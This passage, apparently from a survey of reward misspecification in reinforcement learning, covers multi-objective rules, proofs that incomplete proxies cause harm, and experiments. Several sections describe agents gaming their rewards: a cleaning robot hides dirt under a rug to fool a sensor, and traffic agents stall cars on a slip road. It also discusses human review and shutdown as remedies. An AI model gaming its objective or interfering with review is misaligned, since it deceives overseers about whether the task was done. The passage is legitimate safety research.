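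Multi-objective methods differ in the rule they use to compare policies. A weighted sum is equivalent to a penalty, while a ranking that puts safety first uses task reward only to break ties. A threshold rule ranks the safer policy higher unless both are safe enough, in which case it ranks them by task reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, formally define these rules, along with one that scores each policy by the signal it does worst on.

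Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums cannot produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose the delivery robot also has a middle route that earns 8.8 on average before penalties and crashes on 0.5% of trips. This route beats the long route only if the penalty is below 160, and the short route only if the penalty is above 220, so no penalty makes it the best choice. A crash threshold of 0.5% would select it if the robot has to use the same route every day. A robot that may randomise does not need the middle route, because tossing a coin between the other two gives the same risk and earns 8.95 on average. The weakness therefore matters most where designers rule out randomisation.

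*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) criticises how designers usually set a single reward. They choose some numbers, train the agent, watch what it does and revise the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process" because it stops at the first acceptable policy and leaves better ones undiscovered. The effect of a change is also hard to predict, since raising the delivery robot's penalty changes nothing until the penalty passes the break-even point.

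Their example of this drawback is the control of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. One study combined the two aims in a single reward and obtained acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of trading them off and found better policies. The example covers only one device, but it shows that acceptable behaviour is weak evidence that the numbers in a reward were chosen well.

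A second objection is that fixed weights leave the trade-off to the engineer who sets them. For a reservoir controller, the engineer decides how much flood risk to accept in exchange for electricity, which Hayes and colleagues think the government should decide. They recommend computing a range of good policies and letting the responsible people choose among them. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch policies quickly when priorities change.

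Separate signals also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. With one combined reward, its records show only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. With separate signals, they might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or gave that danger too much weight.

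These are good reasons to keep the signals apart, but people still have to define the signals and choose the weights for a weighted sum, the level for a threshold, or the order for a ranking. In practice, a ranking also needs a tolerance, because two estimates of safety are almost never exactly equal and task reward would otherwise have no influence.

Vamplew and colleagues do not expect people to specify rewards correctly "in one go", and propose regular review of the agent's decisions. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should refer the decision to a person or shut down safely. If there is no time for either, it should act at once and report its action for later review. This works only if the system recognises the parrot as something that matters. In their scheme, adjusting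 a trade-off can be as simple as selecting another policy, but adding an objective that nobody had identified may require changing the system.

### Goals that no single reward can express

Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward function can replace several signals and a rule for ordering policies by them. The reward must put all policies in the same order as the rule does, not just agree on the best one. For *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, they prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the signals gives the same order. Rules that set thresholds or rank the signals therefore have no equivalent Markovian reward, except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

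The delivery robot example shows why a single reward function cannot express a threshold. With a limit of 0.005, policies improve as the share of short trips rises from 0 to 0.5, and any policy with a higher share is worse than all of these. Under a single reward function, each route has a fixed average value, so a policy's total changes linearly with the share of short trips and cannot rise until 0.5 and then drop.

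Penalties fail to reproduce rankings for a different reason. Suppose the robot can also take a scenic route, which is as safe as the long one but earns 7. If safety comes first, always taking the scenic route is better than taking the long route on all but one in every 20,000 trips and the short route on that one, because only the short route can end in a crash. Yet even with a crash penalty of 1,000,000, the second policy scores higher, averaging about 7.5 against 7. A larger penalty would correct this comparison, but the order would reverse again if the short trips were rare enough.

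This does not contradict the proofs that a finite penalty can make the optimal policy safe. Both the ranking and the large penalty put the long route first, and they differ only in how they order the rest. Skalse and Abate also show that for any non-random policy that depends only on the current state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. This is a fair point in general, but the reversal above concerns one crash in two million trips, and few companies would give up an eighth of their revenue to avoid that.

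Proofs show similar limits for two other kinds of goal. One is aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. No general method converts an ordinary reward function into a risk-averse one that works in every environment. The other is a requirement about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer can write a reward for this in one known environment by working out every state from which return is possible, but no single reward expresses it in all environments.

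*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies goals defined by a set of acceptable policies. One example is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. If the agent's state records only its position, no reward function makes exactly these policies optimal. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, because it assigns reward to each choice separately and cannot reward the combination.

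Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a small, fully known environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Random sets are weak evidence of how often this happens with real safety requirements. Their more practical result is a proof that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the robot will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if one exists for each possible location.

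### The case for a single reward

The opposing view goes back to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In a 2021 paper, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, arguing that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They regarded methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a set of reward signals with only one member.

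In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over those histories. They prove that a single Markovian reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

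Cost limits violate two of the standard axioms. *Independence* requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when both are mixed equally with a third option. With a limit of 0.005, the company prefers the long route to the short one because the short one breaks the limit. This preference reverses when each is mixed equally with the long route, because the first mixture is still the long route and earns 8, while the second is a coin toss between the routes that just meets the limit and earns 8.95. *Continuity* requires that some mixture of a better and a worse option be exactly as good as an option ranked between them. The company ranks the long route below the coin toss and above the short route, but adding any more short trips to the coin toss breaks the limit, so no mixture of the coin toss and the short route is exactly as good as the long route.

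A defender of single rewards can argue that the limit is a poor statement of what the company wants. Under the limit, 0.0050 crashes per trip is fine and 0.0051 is unacceptable, although the difference in harm is tiny. If the company can put a price on a crash, a penalty of that size states its goal exactly and a limit distorts it. This argument is much weaker when a regulator or an insurer imposes the limit, because exceeding it then has consequences beyond the harm of the additional crashes. Bowling and colleagues claim only that goals which violate the axioms fall outside the hypothesis, not that every sensible goal satisfies them.

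Some of the counterexamples disappear when the agent's state contains more information. If the agent on the grid remembers its first move, a designer can penalise every change of direction. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel's group that resolves such cases by enlarging the state. They suggest the same remedy for some risk-averse goals, in which the right action depends on how much reward the agent has already received. Enlarging the state does not help with the limit of 0.005, because compliance depends on the crash rate across all the trips the robot might make, which can't be determined from one trip's history.

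Szepesvári takes a position between the two sides. Constrained problems are different from single-reward problems, and combining the rewards is not enough to solve them, but the multiplier method still relies mostly on single-reward algorithms. Szepesvári therefore recommends prioritizing understanding the simpler, single-reward problem.

Both sides assume that the designer already knows what matters. Bowling and colleagues' first axiom, *completeness*, requires the designer to have a preference or a considered indifference between any two outcomes. Skalse and Abate start from a fixed list of signals. A company that has never thought about wet concrete has neither a preference about it nor a signal for it, so splitting the reward into separate objectives leaves the robot just as free to drive through it.

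## Proofs about harms left out of the specification

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. A delivery robot indifferent to wet concrete will drive through it for any advantage, however small. If the route over the concrete earns a reward of 8 and the dry route earns 7.99, the robot ruins the concrete to gain 0.01.

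Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to do harm on average, because the existing state of the world often reflects what people want. A designer can penalise a side effect they foresee, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee them all.

Harms that do not interfere with the task are especially easy to miss. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car may still drive through puddles at full speed and soak people on the pavement, because that minimises travel time. Other harms depend on where people use the system. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner locked on to the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

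### A correct penalty that makes matters worse

An incomplete list of failures can be worse than no list. Suppose a crash does harm worth 200 and the robot can also cut through gardens. The garden route earns 9.5 and never leads to a crash, but it does damage worth 5 that the designer has not listed.

| Route | Value with no penalty | Value with a crash penalty of 200 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
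| Short | 9.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Garden | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Long | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With no penalty, the robot takes the short route, which has a true value of 7.9 per trip. A crash penalty of exactly the right size makes it take the garden route instead, which prevents all crashes but lowers the true value by 3.4, to 4.5.

No crash penalty makes the robot choose the long route. It takes the short route when the penalty is below 40 and the garden route when it is above 40. A cost limit has the same weakness. With a limit of one crash per 100 trips, the robot always takes the short route, and with a limit of zero it always takes the garden route, so the stricter limit produces the worse outcome. A ranking that puts crash safety first also selects the garden route, because the garden and long routes are both crash-free and the garden route earns more.

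The designer could correct the error with a rough estimate of the missing harm, because any penalty above 1.5 for garden damage makes the long route best if the crash penalty stays at 200. An incomplete list of harms does not always lead to a worse outcome. If the garden damage were worth only 1, the garden route would have a true value of 8.5, and the crash penalty would improve the outcome. The crash penalty makes the outcome worse only when the unlisted damage exceeds 1.6, and a designer who has not thought of the damage cannot check whether it does.

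### How low the true value can fall

The robot in the garden loses 3.5 per trip compared with the best route. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such losses have no limit in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each one. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

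The robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. It changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes the proxy. If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Their main theorem concerns the person's true utility U. Take any level u, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings U down to u or below if two conditions hold:

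- For every level of utility, the states that are feasible and worth at least that much form a *compact* set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than that level.
- At least one ignored attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on u.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. From there, the robot can slightly reduce an attribute left out of the proxy, which leaves the score unchanged, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in it. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so a robot that maximises the proxy, by any algorithm, must end up in a state worth less than u.

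In a small example of the mechanism, d measures delivery speed and g measures the condition of the gardens. Both depend on the same land, so d + g cannot exceed 0. The true utility is −2⁻ᵈ − 2⁻ᵍ, so each unit of speed gained halves the loss from slow deliveries, and each unit of garden condition given up doubles the loss from damage. The proxy is d alone.

| Speed d | Gardens g | True utility |
|---|---|---|
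| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The robot improves matters at first, because the gardens have land to spare. After d = 0, each gain in speed does more harm than good, and if the gardens have no lower bound, the loss grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender system as an example. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. The example limits the damage by capping the sum of the four squared attributes at 100. If the proxy weights its two attributes equally, it peaks when each is about 7.1 and the others are 0. Total true utility is then about 14.1, a substantial loss from the possible 20.

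### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem depends most on the assumption that every attribute competes with every other. Some unlisted harms are unrelated to the task, so the robot gains nothing by causing them. Others become less likely when the robot avoids the listed harms. For example, a robot that slows down to avoid hitting people will probably also hit fewer flowerpots.

The floor matters almost as much. If the gardens in the example above cannot get worse than −1, the robot stops at d = 1 with a true utility of −2.5, which is better than the −4.25 it started from. People end up worse off than before only if the floor is below −2. Many real harms have a floor, since a robot can destroy a particular garden only once, but the worst outcome may still be a death.

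The compactness condition also fails if people would accept the same rate of exchange indefinitely. If the true utility were d + g, the robot could keep trading gardens for speed one for one without lowering utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough for the condition to hold. Diminishing returns are plausible for most things people value. For example, the tenth extra unit of delivery speed is usually worth less than the first.

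Finally, the robot has to keep optimising. If it stops anywhere between d = −2 and d = 2, people are better off than at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this point to fixed objectives that reward outcomes rather than actions. They give conditions under which virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They acknowledge that most published cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been benign.

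The model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers this too narrow because a proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply. Cross and colleagues analyse proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off differently. If the set of possible outcomes is bounded, as they assume, the worst result such a proxy can lead to is the worst outcome from which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In their restaurant example, an agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and some proxy of this kind leads it to sacrifice satisfaction completely. The delivery robot can fail in the same way if the designer lists garden damage but sets its penalty at 0.5 instead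 of 5, because the garden route then scores 9 and still beats the long route.

Cross and colleagues also consider a world with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect. In such a world, a proxy can be right about every state except one and still be catastrophic. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings, and the proxy values three settings correctly but rates the one that causes a collision highest. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single error can still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues emphasise that these theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

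### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. A delivery robot under this rule could not damage the gardens, and with a crash penalty of 200 it would take the long route. The rule is hard to apply because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has identified. General penalties on side effects try to achieve this by discouraging change of any kind.

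Their second remedy gives a person regular chances to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This does not help against the worst conceivable robot, which might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first such chance. The only safe response to that robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces the attributes missing from the proxy only as far as its gains require.

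The person then needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, or how much true utility changes when a unit of resources goes into it. At each review, the person puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy also raises true utility. In the example with speed and gardens, speed is 16 times as sensitive at the start, so the person rewards speed. At d = 0 the two sensitivities are equal, the outcome is the best possible, and the person stops the robot.

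This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the reviews. The person must also monitor the attributes missing from the proxy, because when to stop depends on the sensitivity of the gardens. The remedy therefore helps a designer who knows about a harm but cannot fit it into the reward. It helps much less if the designer has never thought of gardens, unless they happen to notice the damage during the reviews.

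Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result but requires the assumptions of both. If the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes at each review, and the robot holds all others constant, the process converges to the best feasible state.

### Ties between harmful and harmless actions

A more modest result needs neither shared resources nor unlimited optimisation. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, divides the true reward into the part used in training and a missing part, and considers a policy that is optimal for the training part. The policy is strictly worse than the best policy for the true reward if three conditions hold in some state:

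1. Another action is also optimal under the training reward.
2. That action has a positive *advantage* under the missing reward. This means that taking it once and then returning to the policy earns more missing reward than following the policy throughout.
3. The policy has some chance of reaching the state.

Suppose the long route has two lanes that each earn 8, and driving in the left lane does damage worth 3 to wet concrete. Training gives the robot no reason to prefer either lane. If it settles on the left one, the right lane has an advantage of 0 under the training reward and 3 under the missing reward. The true advantage is the sum of the two, so switching lanes would improve the true value by 3.

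Adding the advantages in the same way extends the result to actions that are not tied. For a robot on the garden route, the long route has an advantage of −1.5 under the training reward and 5 under the missing reward, for a total of 3.5, so the robot's policy is again worse than it could be. In general, an omission makes a policy suboptimal whenever avoiding the harm is worth more than the training reward given up to avoid it. The loss may be trivial, because the proposition sets no minimum for it.

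Xu applies the result to language models. If training rewards only correct answers, a correct answer that ignores the requested format scores as well as one that follows it. A model can also guess an answer and invent the reasoning afterwards without losing any reward. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break such a tie. A penalty of 0.01 for driving on concrete would move the robot to the right lane, whereas the penalty for garden damage has to exceed 1.5. The designer has to know that the harm exists before adding either penalty.

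### Missing hazards and underestimated hazards

An agent can also fail to predict a harm that is in the specification, and so cause it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use learned models to predict the results of their actions, separates this error from an omission. If a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint, the agent may predict the physical outcome perfectly and still choose it. If the agent underestimates a hazard that is listed, the objective is right but the prediction is wrong.

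An incomplete specification and an inaccurate prediction can both lead the delivery robot to drive through the gardens. With the incomplete specification, the robot correctly predicts that its wheels will crush the flowers, but there is no penalty for crushing them. With the inaccurate prediction, the specification assigns the damage a penalty of 5, but the robot predicts firm ground and a penalty of only 0.5. More accurate predictions would correct only the second error.

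The two errors also differ in how easily engineers can detect them. After one trip through the gardens, the robot with the poor prediction records a penalty of 5 where it predicted 0.5, so its engineers can see that something is wrong. The robot with the incomplete specification predicts and records a penalty of 0 on every trip, however many flowers it destroys, so comparing its predictions with its records doesn't reveal the error.

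### Why a safety check cannot find an omitted harm

A proof that a robot meets its cost limit depends only on the robot's policy, how its environment responds, the listed costs and the limit. Suppose these are identical in two towns where the robot damages gardens. In the first town the gardens are about to become a car park and nobody minds the damage, while in the second the residents value them. Any proof that the robot meets its crash limit in the first town also holds in the second, so the proof doesn't show whether the gardens matter.

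Testing against the same specification also misses the harms left out of it. If the robot completes 10,000 trips without a crash, its engineers can be about 95% confident that the crash rate is below 0.03%, but they learn nothing about garden damage, however many more trips they run. The test can even favour the harmful policy. The garden route passes with no crashes, while the short route has about 100 and fails, although its true value is higher.

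Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about published experiments with learned models. Results showing that an agent met its cost condition do not establish that the specification included every relevant harm. The results are still useful evidence about the harms the researchers listed.

Finding an omitted harm requires information from outside the specification, such as a complaint from a resident or an inspection of the street after the robot has passed. Better sensors are not enough because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone objects to it. The same group has set up a public repository where researchers can report side effects found in deployed systems.

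## Experiments with simulated robots and gridworlds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including motorway traffic and an Atari game, and scored them on the true reward, the one the designers intended. They also varied the agents' capability, for instance by using larger neural networks or longer training. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true score dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. In the traffic task, a reward for average speed led a large network to keep cars waiting on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway stayed fast.

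Later experiments have tested errors one at a time. One large study found settings in which even completely wrong rewards did little harm.

### A larger penalty for hitting a pillar

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested whether a larger collision penalty makes a robot arm keep its distance from obstacles. The simulated arm had to reach a goal behind two upright pillars. The pillars stood in almost the same place each time, shifting by up to 15 mm, but the arm could not sense their position or size and learned about them only through its reward. It could pass through the pillars and carry on, but during training it received a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside one. Each pillar had a radius of 30 mm during training, and Hao then tested the trained arms on pillars with radii of up to 55 mm.

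Hao retrained the arm with penalties of 5 and 10, which are 25 and 50 times the original. At 10, the penalty for a single step inside a pillar is twice the bonus for reaching the goal. Each trained arm attempted 50 goals. The table gives the average clearance from the 30 mm pillars and the share of attempts in which the arm reached its goal without a collision.

| Reward | Runs | Clearance | Success, 30 mm | Success, 40 mm | Success, 55 mm |
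|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 plus a proximity penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The largest penalty reduced the collisions it was meant to prevent. With 30 mm pillars, the collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. But with the widest pillars, only two of the ten arms trained with this penalty still succeeded in at least half of their trials.

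An arm receives no collision penalty whether it misses a pillar by 1 mm or by 100 mm. Each step also reduces the reward by 0.05, so the best collision-free path passes very close to the pillars. Raising the collision penalty lowers the reward for contact but still leaves near misses unpenalized. The largest penalty may have helped at all only because the pillars drift, so an arm that passes very close will sometimes touch one that has moved.

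Hao's proximity penalty changes which states the designer penalises. The penalty is 1.5 per step at the pillar's surface, about 0.24 at 48 mm and zero beyond 80 mm. All 30 arms trained with it succeeded in at least half of their trials with the widest pillars. Their paths were about 19% longer. Doubling the penalty's weight stopped three of ten arms from learning to reach the goal.

The arm needed the proximity penalty even when it could observe the pillars. In 20 further runs, Hao provided these observations but penalised only collisions, and the arm still hit the widest pillars in 83% of trials.

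The study covers one task and only two larger penalties, so an even larger penalty might work, although Hao warns that it could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Hao did not test constrained methods. A limit on collisions would also not enforce clearance unless the designer included it in the cost function.

### Penalising an agent for needing rescue

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, applied the penalty before a failure occurs. During training, a rule checks each proposed action. If the action looks too dangerous, a backup controller takes over and the learning algorithm records a penalty, as if the episode had ended there. After training, the agent runs without the rule, so it must have learned to avoid dangerous actions on its own.

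One of Wagener and colleagues' test robots was the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for forward speed. It counts as fallen if one part of its body leaves a set range of heights. The researchers varied the penalty under two kinds of rule. One used a planner that simulated 16 steps ahead, and the other predicted only that body part's height at the next step.

Under both rules, larger penalties made the trained robot safer and slower, and it learned to be safe earlier in training. The penalty only had to be above zero with the planner, but it had to be fairly large with the one-step rule. In the main comparison, with eight runs and a penalty of 0.1, the one-step rule prevented every violation during training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once it ran alone.

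Wagener and colleagues think the one-step rule often acts too late. Any penalty above zero is enough to make the optimal policy avoid intervention if the agent has an action that would not trigger the rule in every state where it might intervene. But when the robot is already toppling, every action may trigger the rule, so the penalty can influence only earlier decisions. The reward collected before that point can then outweigh the penalty.

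In one example, an agent can earn a reward of 1 now by entering a path that leads unavoidably to a penalty, or earn nothing by staying off it. Discounting makes the penalty count for less the longer the path is, so for any fixed penalty, a long enough path makes entering worthwhile. The bounds of Thomas and colleagues also depend on discounting. A designer who can attach the penalty to the last avoidable mistake, which here is entering the path, needs a much smaller one.

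### Tighter limits

The proofs about penalties predict sudden changes in behaviour at particular values, and Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) observed some in *HASARD*. HASARD is a set of six tasks, built on the engine of the video game Doom, in which the agent sees first-person images. In one test, the researchers subtracted a weighted cost from the reward and varied the weight. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down into a cave and incurs a cost for fall damage.

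| Weight on cost | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Precipice Plunge: reward | Precipice Plunge: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 609.7 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 441.6 | 399.1 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 196.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 203.5 | 1.2 |

In the cave, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 barely reduced the damage, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 removed over 99% of what remained. A weight of 2 worked well there, but with the same weight in Remedy Rush, the agent collected nothing. A weight tuned on either task would therefore have been a bad choice for the other.

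Tomilin and colleagues also compared soft constraints, which allow a limited cost per episode, with hard constraints, which allow none. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and ran each experiment with five random seeds. The rewards below are for PPOLag, an algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, on the easiest level of each task.

| Task | Reward, soft constraint | Reward, hard constraint |
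|---|---|---|
| Carry weapons without overloading | 7.5 | 0.01 |
| Collect items among lava | 42.4 | 1.2 |
| Collect health items, avoid poison | 36.4 | 0.01 |
| Shoot enemies, spare bystanders | 29.1 | 0.15 |
| Climb down a cave without falling | 147.2 | 194.4 |
| Detonate barrels without hurting anyone | 21.5 | 0.03 |

In five of the six tasks, the agent under a hard constraint earned almost no reward, mostly because it chose to do nothing. Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that an agent can avoid all safety penalties, so a limit of zero did not make the tasks impossible. The agents failed to find the safe and useful policies that exist because early exploration brought heavy penalties and little reward. The researchers suggest starting with a generous limit and gradually lowering it to zero, but they did not test this.

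The exception is the cave, where the agent under the hard constraint learned to reach the bottom with almost no falls and earned more reward than it had with a budget. A strict limit can therefore help when the agent can find a safe route.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit, because in the hard version a violation also ends the episode or destroys the agent's progress. In the weapons task, an overloaded agent drops everything it carries. Plain PPO, which ignores costs, learned from this loss to leave heavy weapons alone, which PPOLag had failed to learn from the cost signal. PPO earned a reward of 14.0 and overloaded itself in only about one episode in 14.

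In a separate test, Tomilin and colleagues varied only the budget. PPOLag stayed close to each budget, but tighter budgets lowered its reward, in some tasks far out of proportion to the change in budget. The choice of algorithm also matters, though in *CRAX*, a later benchmark with the same first author, none of seven safe learning methods did best on every task.

### Exploits that nobody named

In Hao's and Tomilin's experiments, the designer had listed the hazards, which were pillars and poison. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) instead studies an agent that gets a good sensor reading without doing its job. A cleaning robot moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. Its reward follows a sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, but the true objective is the number of patches that reach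 the bin. The robot can raise the count without binning the dirt, either by covering it with a rug or by picking it up and never delivering it.

Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt and the other always delivered it. Their sensor scores were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, although the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 patches on average. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward for 500 episodes on a single layout. In the final test run, the agent covered two patches and delivered none.

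The proposed fix adds a penalty of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracts twice this penalty from the reward. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches.

Osei also proves that, in this grid, the gain in the sensor score equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. If a designer caps the total cost at K, the robot's deliveries can fall short of its sensor gain by at most K. The experiment had no such cap.

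This is modest evidence that the cost worked. Each result comes from one final run on one layout. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. When an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, the agent drifted back towards its old behaviour. Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but the reported cost was 1 with no covering, so the agent must have finished the run still holding a patch of dirt. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because its sensor score implies three cleared cells but the accounting lists two.

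The proof works only if all the dirt the robot handles ends up covered, delivered or still in its grip. Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt into the next room. The sensor score would rise by 1 with no delivery and no penalty, so the equation would fail. With the penalty, covering a patch earns 1 − 2 = −1 in training, while sweeping it next door would earn 1, as much as delivering it and usually sooner. The penalty would then move the robot from an exploit the designer had named to one the designer had missed, much as a crash penalty moved the delivery robot into the gardens. Osei's grid has no such exploit, so the experiment could not reveal one.

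A designer can also name the right hazard but rely on a detector that misses part of it. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) trained a controller to balance a 2 kg bar upright while a safety monitor wrongly marked some unsafe positions as safe. They added a second learning component that used the monitor's reports to estimate which other states were unsafe and blocked actions that seemed to lead to them. Safety violations fell by 37%, and the controller learned faster.

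This approach can work when a state that the monitor misses tends to lead to one that it reports. A bar leaning a little too far will soon lean much too far, so the later alarm is evidence that the earlier lean was also unsafe. Crushing flowers never leads to a crash, so such a component could not learn from a crash monitor to avoid it. Ro and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the estimate covers every state that is actually unsafe.

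### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

The strongest evidence that a wrong specification can be harmless comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023). In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries actions itself. The researchers replaced the true rewards in standard sets of recordings with one of three wrong ones: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

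One task used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. On several sets of hopper recordings, agents trained on wrong rewards performed much better than the behaviour in the recordings, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards included a term for falling. For the hopper and two other walking robots, the researchers averaged each result over ten runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

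Li and colleagues attribute this to the pessimism of offline algorithms and to where the recordings end. Offline algorithms have no evidence about situations outside the recordings, so they assume the worst about them. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem in which leaving the recorded situations is penalized. The recordings stop when the hopper falls, and for the tests with wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the final step of each fall. Falling therefore takes the agent outside the recordings, so a pessimistic algorithm learns to keep the hopper upright.

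This effect can be strong. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of 0, the algorithm assigns −1 to each unrecorded step, and the discount factor is 0.99. A fall after 50 steps then has a discounted return of −60.5, while staying upright for 1,000 steps has a return of at least −0.004. Reversing the reward does not make falling attractive either, because the algorithm treats whatever follows a fall as at least as bad as the worst recorded reward.

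A similar effect appeared in robot-arm tasks such as pushing an object or inserting a peg. For each of 15 tasks, the researchers made 10 recordings with a competent program and 100 with a noisy version of it. They stopped failed attempts after 500 steps but treated successes in the data as lasting indefinitely. When trained with wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally did as well as an agent that only imitated the recordings, and on several tasks they did better.

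The effect disappears when the recordings or the algorithm change:

- Every half-cheetah recording lasts exactly 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly, so staying within the recordings says little about quality. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, although that was enough for expert-level performance when experts had made the recordings.
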